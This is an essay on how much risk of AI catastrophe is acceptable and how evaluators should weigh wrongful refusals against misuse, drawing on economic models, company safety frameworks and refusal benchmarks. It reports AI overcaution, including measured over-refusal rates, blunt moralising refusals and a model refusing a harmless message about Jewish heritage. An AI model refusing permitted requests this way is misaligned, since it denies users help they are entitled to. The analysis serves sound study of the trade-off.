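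The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, because AI might help humanity survive other threats it faces. Häggström doesn't give a number, but says his is far below the current risk, which he believes is above 10%. He also warns against applying 2% to each new model separately, since the risks would add up.

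Aaronson's reason is about benefits, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. The economist Charles Jones includes them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use increases consumption by 10%, but also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The society should continue as long as

δ × v < g

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, which makes v about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because additional consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

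How quickly v rises depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how fast additional consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people are. With a curvature above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit.

If the yearly risk is 1%, the society should stop when v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches 33%. With a curvature of 2, the society should stop after 4.5 years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction. With a curvature of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, having run a 2% risk. But if the yearly risk is 2%, it should never start, because 2% times v's starting value of 6 is already more than the 10% growth rate. Jones says he made up both yearly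 risks for illustration.

His second model has a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either everyone dies at once or consumption grows much faster, and perhaps the death rate halves as well. Jones also considers an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

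| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk, because people already have most of the utility that consumption can provide. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and in this model extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

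Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones discounts future welfare less, the 7.1% falls to 3.1%, because the welfare lost to extinction counts for more. But the 30.4% rises to 91.2%, because later generations would also live longer. In his simplified case, the same number of people are born each year and AI would double their lifespans. The population would eventually double too, so someone who wants to maximize total human welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction. Many people would reject that conclusion, and they can do so without disputing his assumptions about AI.

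### How moral assumptions move the number

The following example is a simplified illustration with invented numbers and is not one of Jones's results. Suppose extinction is worth 0, life today is worth 6, and a safe release would make consumption 50 times as high. If u₀ is welfare today and u₁ is welfare after a safe release, then releasing is worth the risk p when (1 − p) × u₁ > u₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

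1 − u₀/u₁

With logarithmic utility, welfare rises from 6 to 6 + ln 50, or about 9.9, and the acceptable risk is about 39%. With a curvature of 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so welfare rises only to 6.98 and the acceptable risk is 14%. With a curvature of 3, welfare is 6.5 − 1/(2c²), which rises to just under 6.5, and the acceptable risk is 8%.

Jones's figures for infinite consumption, 7.1% and 2.6%, are lower mainly because the society he models would keep growing by 2% a year without AI. People who expect to become richer anyway have less reason to gamble on AI.

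The acceptable risk is much lower when later generations share it. Suppose the abundance would arrive one generation later even without a release now, and that 1,000 later generations would enjoy it if humanity survived. Releasing now would benefit only the current generation but risk catastrophe for all 1,001. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk falls from 39% to about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

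The value given to extinction is also a moral choice. Setting it at 0 treats extinction as no worse than the loss of the lives people would have had. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is a further tragedy might set it at −6, which would lower the 39% to 25%. Jones notes that in his models, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that this view would lower the cutoffs.

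The answer also depends on whose welfare goes into the formula. With a curvature of 2, a person who consumes a third of the average has a welfare of 4 and would accept a 42% risk for the same 50-fold increase. A person who consumes three times the average would accept only about 5%. The poorer person would accept more risk because they have more to gain and less to lose, not because they are more reckless. A developer that asks its well-paid staff what risk is acceptable may therefore get a different answer than most of the world would give.

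Economists can estimate the curvature of a utility function from how people choose between safe and risky incomes, so it is partly a factual matter. But someone still has to decide whether those choices are a suitable guide to risking everyone's lives, and an AI evaluator that uses a standard value has decided that they are.

An AI system could also make a mistake. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses in AI development. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had made it settle on suboptimal solutions. With the corrected code, pausing was optimal for some of the values tested.

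### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at much higher acceptable probabilities of catastrophe. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and he objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

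In his simplest case, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence they would have about 1,400, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, then life expectancy rises when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

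The 97% compares launching immediately with never launching. Most people who want to slow AI down would rather launch later, once it is safer, and Bostrom's next model allows for this. Waiting has a cost, because 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime, but it also gives researchers time to reduce the risk. From his formula for the best launch date, it follows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

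(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate with it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of launching. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. If it falls by half each year, they should wait until it is about 3%, and if it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait would be about nine years.

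These risks are still very high but far below 97%, and the only change is that waiting is now an option. An evaluator therefore can't say whether a 10% risk is acceptable without some idea of how much safer the system would be in a year.

Most of the remaining gap between Bostrom and Jones comes from how much longer people would live and how much the distant future counts. Using Bostrom's death rate in Jones's formula, with infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, raises the cutoff from 7.1% to about 50%. The cutoff doesn't rise much further even if nobody ever dies, because Jones discounts future welfare. Bostrom's simplest case counts the thousandth year of life as much as the coming year. His later models discount the future by 3% a year and give additional years somewhat less value as life gets longer. Both changes usually favour longer waits, though discounting can favour an earlier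 launch if life afterwards would be much better.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. One version includes safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass hardly helps to tell them apart. Such tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems, and he stresses that they are useful only if decision-makers will act on the results.

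Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. He says it does not, on its own, support any particular policy. He expects the old, the sick and the poor to favour an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and he thinks giving priority to the worst off would justify launching sooner.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks these restrictions. He finds it reckless to publish the case for existing people first and postpone the rest, and he suspects that Bostrom could use the restriction to disown conclusions that readers will take as advice. Bostrom states the restriction openly in his paper's subtitle, but it greatly affects the answer. In the simplified example above, adding 1,000 generations divided the acceptable risk by about 1,000.

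Häggström also objects that most people do not mainly want to maximize their years of healthy life. He thinks that if someone offered them a lifespan of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030, most would think the offer was mad. He cites no survey, so this is a guess. If he is right, Bostrom's calculation may be a poor guide to what existing people want, even though it counts only them. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because the young care about the old and the old care about the young.

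How much risk people will accept can also depend on whose interests they count. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. If so, giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer, because they might then launch a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

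### Consent

Most people have never been asked whether they accept the risks of superintelligence, whereas patients can choose whether to have surgery. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, and they can do so because the driver asks them first.

On a strict view of rights, nobody may expose another person to a risk of death without their permission. This would rule out driving, flying and most industry, since they all put bystanders in some danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker condition, that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. I may endanger you slightly by driving because you may do the same to me and we both benefit from roads. Releasing a dangerous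 AI system is harder to defend this way if its developers would get most of the benefit while everyone shared the danger.

Contractualists, such as T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They disagree about when to assess people's complaints. Ex ante contractualists compare what each person can expect to gain or lose before anyone knows the outcome, so they can easily justify a vaccine that protects every child but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. Ex post contractualists assess complaints by what actually happens, so a child who dies from the vaccine has a very strong complaint, however unlikely the death was.

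Bostrom's calculation could support an ex ante argument, since almost everyone alive would have a longer life expectancy. But whether each person benefits depends partly on what that person wants, and someone who does not care about living to 1,400 may reasonably object to the risk. The ex post version looks much stricter, because everyone killed in an extinction would have the strongest possible complaint. However, people who die of a disease that superintelligence would have cured can complain about the delay. Contractualists who take both complaints seriously still have to compare them, and the theory alone doesn't give them an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

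Häggström instead argues for a procedure based on collective consent, with elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. If every person had to consent, any one of them could veto a project that affects the whole world. But without a veto, people could not opt out, so their consent would not be informed consent in the medical sense. He later suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

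A majority vote would give the decision far more legitimacy than a company's own judgment. But it would not fully answer the rights-based objection, because the minority would still face a risk it had refused, and young children and future people could not vote. For some dangers, governments have avoided setting a number. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons instead of limiting the risk.

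### What developers say they will accept

In ordinary risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of the planning stage. The organisation later compares its results with those criteria. Setting them in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the result.

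AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most of these describe in words the harms that the company would not tolerate, but usually without much precision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

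None of the 12 companies stated its tolerance as a combination of a harm's severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and had no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind said its thresholds for misaligned models were exploratory and deliberately attached no acceptance criteria to them. No company described how it had chosen its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice or public input.

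These low scores warrant some caution. Three of the six reviewers had helped write the standard they used. That standard draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have had decades to develop their methods. The reviewers also scored companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. But outsiders have little other evidence of what risk a company will accept.

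Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. When a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. This looks like a technical rule, but it contains an implicit tolerance. In an invented example, suppose that 10 groups a year would try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, that the safeguards would stop 95% of them, and that each remaining attempt would have a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is

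10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

or one every 200 years. A company that approves this release has accepted that risk, even if nobody there did the multiplication. If it required safeguards that stopped 99% of attempts, it would be accepting one attack every 1,000 years.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for real frameworks because the numbers are missing. Stelling and colleagues found that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them. Most also defined dangerous capabilities in vague terms, such as "meaningful uplift".

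European rules require more structure but still let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, including measurable risk tiers based at least on what the model can do, and leave a margin for error. The code does not specify what probability of catastrophe should separate an acceptable tier from an unacceptable one. It also requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. A signatory can therefore set all the required criteria and still tolerate much more risk than its competitors.

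### Marginal risk

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. This is sensible for deciding whether withholding one model would help, since an equally dangerous one may already be available elsewhere.

How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. A model that gives detailed advice on making a toxin may add a great deal to what people can find with a search engine but almost nothing to what they can get from a rival's model. Both comparisons may be accurate, and a company can make its product look safer by reporting only the second.

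Stelling and colleagues found clauses of this kind in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks they reviewed. Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Meta's criterion for stopping development applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Read literally, that criterion could exclude two equally dangerous models, because neither would uniquely enable the threat.

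The baseline can also rise with each release. Suppose developers release a model only if it raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by no more than 10% compared with the models already available. After ten such releases, the chance could be as much as 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the beginning. Every developer would have followed the rule without anyone deciding that the final risk was acceptable.

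An evaluator can guard against this by reporting both total and marginal risk, and by keeping one dated baseline that does not change with each release. The marginal figure helps a company see what its own decision would change. Governments also need the total because they may be able to restrict every developer at once, and then the excuse that someone else will release the model no longer applies.

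### What to do with the word "low"

In 2026, Anthropic's published assessments have described the risk of catastrophe in words such as "very low" and "low". An AI evaluator asked to confirm that a new model's risk is "low" has to work out whether the word refers to a probability, a comparison with other companies, or a judgment that the risk is low enough to release the model. The last of these already includes a tolerance, so anyone who treats it as an estimate and then applies their own tolerance will judge the same risk by two standards.

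People disagree widely about what words for probability mean, even when they know the subject well. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, once asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their probabilities ranged from 20% to 80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by defining its terms numerically. Its "very unlikely" means less than 10%, which may be reassuring for a change in rainfall but would be alarming for human extinction.

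The evaluator should first ask for the missing details, such as the harm, the period, the baseline and the highest acceptable probability. If nobody will supply them, it can still test whether the ambiguity matters. Suppose "low" might reasonably mean below 0.1%, below 1% or below 10%. An estimate of 0.01% is low on all three readings and one of 20% is low on none, so the evaluator can answer in both cases. An estimate of 0.5% is low on the second and third readings but not the first. The evaluator should report that estimate and explain which reading leads to which verdict, so that the people responsible have to choose.

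An AI system judging safety might try to infer the acceptable probability from past decisions. The release of Claude Fable 5.1 shows that Anthropic accepts a risk it calls "low", but not what probability the company had in mind. Even if that probability were known, adopting it would mean assuming, as Starr did, that a risk somebody has taken was reasonable.

The worst option is for the evaluator to choose what "low" means without disclosing its definition. The level of caution it learned in training would then determine the borderline cases, and readers would see only that the model had passed. Agreeing on a meaning after the tests is nearly as bad, because a company that has just seen an estimate of 0.8% has an obvious reason to decide that "low" meant below 1%.

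## Weighing wrongful refusals against harm

A popular model answers or refuses millions of requests a day, whereas a company makes only a few release decisions a year. A wrongful refusal, in which the model refuses a request it should have answered, is a false alarm, and an answer that helps someone do harm is a miss. AI evaluators affect the balance between these errors when they grade refusals, since developers use the grades to train and compare models. They also affect it when they recommend a setting for a classifier that automatically blocks requests. For both tasks, they need to know how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harm.

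### The price of one more stopped misuse

Suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 requests and that 100 of them are malicious. On setting A, its classifier stops 95 of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses about 10,000 harmless ones. On setting B, it stops 80 and wrongly refuses about 1,000. These numbers are invented. Moving from B to A stops 15 more misuses and adds 9,000 wrongful refusals, so the price of each extra misuse stopped is

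9,000 / 15 = 600 wrongful refusals

A is better only if stopping one more misuse is worth more than avoiding 600 wrongful refusals. The threshold formula F / (F + M) gives the same result. A alone refuses 9,015 requests, of which 15, or about 0.17%, are malicious. With F = 1 and M = 600, the threshold is also about 0.17%.

An evaluator could make A look much better by reporting an average. Overall, A wrongly refuses about 105 people for each misuse it stops. But B already stops the first 80 misuses with 12.5 wrongful refusals each, so the choice between the settings depends only on whether stopping the last 15 justifies A's additional refusals.

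If a wrongful refusal makes someone spend five minutes rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere, 600 refusals take up 50 hours. Few people would spend 50 hours of strangers' time to stop one spam email, but many would to stop a fraud that takes someone's savings.

The number of wrongful refusals for each extra misuse stopped also depends on how common misuse is, just as the best cutoff for the tuberculosis test depended on prevalence. If 1,000 of the million requests were malicious and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, there would be about 60 wrongful refusals for each extra misuse stopped. With only 10 malicious requests, there would be about 6,000. Not every stopped request prevents a harm, either. If half of the people A stops get the same help from another model, there are 1,200 wrongful refusals for each harm prevented, double the original figure.

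### When a few misuses could be catastrophic

Suppose that stopping an ordinary misuse is worth 50 wrongful refusals, so that B is clearly better. Now add a small chance of disaster: one malicious request in 10,000 would lead to a catastrophe that stopping it would prevent. If the catastrophe is as bad as K wrongful refusals, stopping an average misuse is worth about

50 + K / 10,000

This is more than 600 when K is above 5.5 million. At five minutes each, 5.5 million refusals add up to about 52 years, roughly what a person loses by dying at 30, so a single death would be about enough to make A the better setting. An attack that killed 1,000 people would be enough even if only one malicious request in 10 million led to it. People who deny that any number of short delays can be as bad as a death would choose A at an even lower risk of harm.

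This calculation assumes that the 15 extra misuses are as likely as the others to be catastrophic. If B already catches every request for help with a weapon, and the only extra misuses A catches are petty scams, the risk of disaster should not affect the choice between them. The average doesn't show this, so an evaluator should look at what kinds of misuse only the stricter setting catches.

Developers can also be strict about only the most dangerous topics. If 20,000 of the million requests concern biology, using setting A for those and B for the rest would add about 180 wrongful refusals instead of 9,000. Most users would notice no difference. This policy may still be right, but the added refusals would fall almost entirely on biologists, doctors and students, rather than being a small inconvenience spread over everyone.

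### Who gets refused

Counting refusals gives each one the same weight, whether the person refused is a bored teenager or a nurse on a night shift. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of a request that is meant to be harmless but carries a high risk of unintended harm. Suppose that 100 of the 9,000 extra refusals go to nurses checking a dangerous dose, and that each of those is as bad as 100 ordinary refusals. The total harm from the extra refusals then rises from the equivalent of 9,000 ordinary refusals to 18,900, or from 600 to 1,260 for each extra misuse stopped.

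Refusing security staff can cause the harm that the classifier is there to prevent. A defender who wants to know how an attack works may ask almost the same question as the attacker. Suppose 300 of the extra refusals go to defenders, and each refusal creates a 1% chance of a break-in as bad as the misuses A stops. That causes 3 break-ins, so A prevents 12 more harms than B instead of 15, with 750 extra refusals for each one. If the chance is 5%, the refusals cause 15 break-ins, which cancel out the 15 misuses A prevents, and A is worse than B however much anyone values stopping a misuse.

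Overall rates can also hide a burden on one group. Suppose 50,000 of the harmless requests are in a language the classifier handles badly, and it wrongly refuses 10% of them. If it refuses about 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is still 1%. But half of the 10,000 wrongful refusals fall on 5% of users, whom the classifier refuses 19 times as often as everyone else. These users may also have fewer alternatives, since other companies' models often handle the same languages badly. The decision to accept such a setting should therefore consider fairness as well as the overall balance between wrongful refusals and harm.

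An AI evaluator may be unable to tell whether a refusal was appropriate. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, tested language models as judges of other models' refusals. In an initial trial with 50 prompts per language, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked, although the models had explicit instructions to act as judges. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations also warns that slang, coded terms and crisis services vary by region, so a test translated from English may fail to recognise a dangerous message or a good reply.

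### Measuring both errors

Developers have often tested for harmful answers and needless refusals separately. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using four English-language sets of prompts. OR-Bench includes harmless requests that look dangerous, XSTest pairs safe requests with similar unsafe ones, ToxiGen contains hateful statements about social groups, and BOLD consists of mostly harmless text openings based on Wikipedia. Two grader models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, classified each of the more than 7.1 million responses as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

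The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that it answered unsafely. These are the OR-Bench results for five of the models, based on the Llama grader's verdicts.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
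| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |

Airavata, a model built for India, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Across all the models, how often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it gave harmful answers.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures do not trade off predictably. That is true when comparing different models, but within a single classifier, fewer misses still mean more false alarms.

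An evaluator can prefer Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-3-8B without deciding how bad a refusal is, because Qwen did better on both measures. Choosing between Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B requires a moral judgment, because Falcon refused more but gave no harmful answers. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, as in the example above, and the models behaved as they did on OR-Bench, Falcon would wrongly refuse about 540,000 more requests than Qwen for each extra misuse it stopped. The real number would be lower, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline requests than OR-Bench. The difference in harmful answers is also small enough to be due to chance.

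The results depended heavily on the prompts. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench and 0.2% of those in ToxiGen. Two evaluators who each used only one of these tests could rank the same models very differently.

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models from the same family behave alike across generations, and attribute this to how each company trains its models after pretraining. The evidence for this is weaker. On ToxiGen, over-refusal rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 17.1% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. The differences between families were also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An evaluator should test a new model instead of assuming that it inherits its predecessor's balance.

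Models were too cautious about some groups and not cautious enough about others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When one user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama-3-8B refused to respond because its reply might seem discriminatory. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model. A model can make both errors with the same group, refusing to discuss its members' lives and helping others insult them.

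The two graders' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99 across models, but their harmful-answer rates had a correlation of only 0.36. On ToxiGen, the Qwen grader put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-answer rate at 1.12%, ten times the Llama grader's 0.11%. The graders' verdicts differed most on answers that combined some help with a warning or disclaimer. One author checked 50 disputed XSTest cases and agreed with the Llama grader on 47 and the Qwen grader on 41. Since those matches add up to more than 50, the check must have counted refusals and safe answers as the same verdict.

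The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are mostly small, so their rates do not describe the leading products of 2026. The disagreement between graders matters more for current systems, because the number of misses directly affects the trade-off between wrongful refusals and harm. Graders with the same values can recommend opposite settings if their counts of misses differ tenfold.

### Turning two rates into one score

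Buyers often want a single number, and in December Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced one in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Its index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. The company gives the first share more weight because of the kinds of harm it tests, and includes the second because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score.

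Averaging the refusal rate on malicious requests with the answer rate on harmless ones implies an exchange rate between misuses and wrongful refusals. In a set of 100 malicious and 999,900 harmless requests, setting A refuses 95% of the malicious requests and answers 99% of the harmless ones, for a simple average of 97%. Setting B scores 80% and 99.9%, for an average of about 90%. A scores much higher, but it stops only 15 more misuses while wrongly refusing about 9,000 more harmless requests, so it is the worse choice for anyone who values stopping a misuse at less than 600 wrongful refusals. Because one percentage point is one malicious request but 9,999 harmless ones, equal weighting treats one misuse as being as bad as about 10,000 wrongful refusals. Giving more weight to the refusal rate on malicious requests raises that figure further.

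A ratio that high may be right for the harms in this index. Artificial Analysis started with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out areas such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgment or context. But to choose a classifier setting for ordinary requests, an evaluator should multiply each rate by the number of people affected before weighing them, and should not use such a score.

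### Getting better at telling requests apart

A more accurate system wrongly refuses fewer people for each additional misuse it stops. If a new classifier stopped 95 misuses while wrongly refusing only 2,000 people, it would stop 15 more misuses than B, with about 67 additional wrongful refusals for each one instead of 600. Far more people could then agree on the stricter setting.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) tried to improve how models reason about suspicious requests before answering. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models that write out their reasoning. The reasoning rarely explored how someone might carry out the request, but when it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that avoids thinking about the harmful reading of an ambiguous request has no way to rule it out, so it refuses.

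The method uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. On harmful prompts, the model receives separate rewards for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for ending with a safe answer. On harmless prompts, it is rewarded for being helpful. An automated moderation tool scores harm from 0 to 1, and the reward for harmful reasoning stops rising once the score reaches 0.3.

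The first version failed. It added the two rewards together and applied the total to everything the model wrote. The model's reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then applied each reward only to the part of the text it scored. They report that the resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of its size and type, and performed about as well as a model more than four times as large. It also resisted attacks that insert harmful text into a model's reasoning.

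SEAR can reduce both wrongful refusals and harmful answers, but it does not remove the moral choice of how to weigh them. It learns what counts as harmful from the moderation tool, so it inherits that tool's decisions on borderline cases. A company using SEAR would also have to hide the model's reasoning from users, since the reasoning may contain the help that the model leaves out of its answer.

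### Answering in part

A model can give a partial answer instead of answering fully or refusing. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to give safe completions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these as responses that address what the user needs without providing harmful details. The training focuses on whether the answer is safe, while earlier methods focused on whether the request looked harmful. If someone asks how thieves open cars with keyless locks, a safe completion might explain that thieves relay the signal from the key and recommend a pouch that blocks it, but leave out the equipment and the steps.

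Partial answers can considerably change the number of wrongful refusals per stopped misuse. Suppose the model still refuses everything that setting B refuses but partly answers the 9,015 requests that only A would refuse. If a partial answer gives harmless users 80% of what they need and removes 90% of the harm from a malicious request, the effect is equivalent to 1,800 extra wrongful refusals and 13.5 extra stopped misuses, or about 133 refusals per misuse. The percentages are invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate them separately for each topic. A general explanation of a disease may be nearly all that a patient wants, but a programmer who asks for working code can do little with a general explanation.

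A partial answer may also spare people some embarrassment. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most of their refusals were blunt and moralising. Most models justified refusing by calling the request wrong, instead of citing a rule or their own inability. That may be appropriate for someone planning blackmail, but a nurse whose question only looks suspicious is accused of wrongdoing and gets no answer. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which users preferred safe general information to an unexplained refusal.

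Partial answers are harder to grade. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a grader, it matched human labels 95% of the time on whether a model had complied, but only 83% of the time on whether a model that did not comply had provided a useful alternative. An evaluator that misses such alternatives will count a careful partial answer as a plain refusal, and models trained on its grades may stop giving partial answers.

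Another option is to answer and check afterwards. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic does this with notes that Claude writes after its replies. At the notes' 1% false-positive rate, the system would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations in the example above, as many as setting A wrongly refuses. But the users in those conversations would have received their answers, and reviewers could read the most urgent cases first. Zhang and colleagues say the notes have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Later review works best against misuse that takes many conversations and is little use when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

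### A reply as a policy

In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to treat a reply as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. This is sensible because a model usually cannot tell who is asking and will respond to the same words in much the same way many times.

Suppose 10,000 people ask how to find tracking software on a phone. Of these, 9,990 fear that someone is watching them, and 10 want to learn how to hide the software better. A full answer is the best policy unless helping one stalker is more than 999 times as bad as failing one frightened person. Now suppose 10,000 people ask how to make a nerve agent last longer in storage, and nearly all of them are students or merely curious. They lose little if the model refuses, while answering the wrong person might lead to thousands of deaths. Refusing could be the best policy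 even if only one in a million of the people asking was dangerous. A model that considered only the most likely intention would answer both questions, because the person asking is almost certainly harmless in each case.

The right policy depends on the setting, because the people who ask about lethal doses on a hospital's own system differ from those who ask a public chatbot. What users say about themselves also matters, though they may lie. If nurses mention their job three times as often as malicious users pretend to be nurses, the claim triples the odds that the sender is genuine. This effect may fade once people learn that the claim works, because more malicious users will then make it.

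An AI evaluator can apply the rule by grading a reply on what it would do for each person who might have sent the message, rather than on whether this particular user turned out to be honest. It would still have to guess the mix of senders and decide how much each outcome matters, but it could write down both judgments for people to check.

### Whether refusal is a cheap default

Many people think a model should refuse when in doubt, because a user who is refused can rephrase the question, search the web or try another model, while the victim of an attack may have no second chance and never agreed to the risk. This argument is strongest for the harms in Artificial Analysis' index, where a request for the harmful thing has no legitimate purpose. It is weaker in medicine, biology and computer security, where people with good and bad aims need much of the same information.

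Others argue that failing to help is itself a harm, as Anthropic did in its 13 November 2026 paper on safety evaluations. The paper defines a safety test by whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, so a refusal can fail. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the paper's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model could do well on a test that counts refusals even though it offers no support and puts nobody in touch with a person who could help. Ryan also quotes Anthropic's statement that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" when someone is in crisis.

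The paper recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal. According to Business Standard, a model should not give instructions for a cyberattack but should be able to explain how organisations can protect themselves against one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to take over-refusal seriously, because it sells access to its models and loses customers when they refuse too much. It also has reason to fear blame for an attack. The suicide example is convincing whatever Anthropic's motives.

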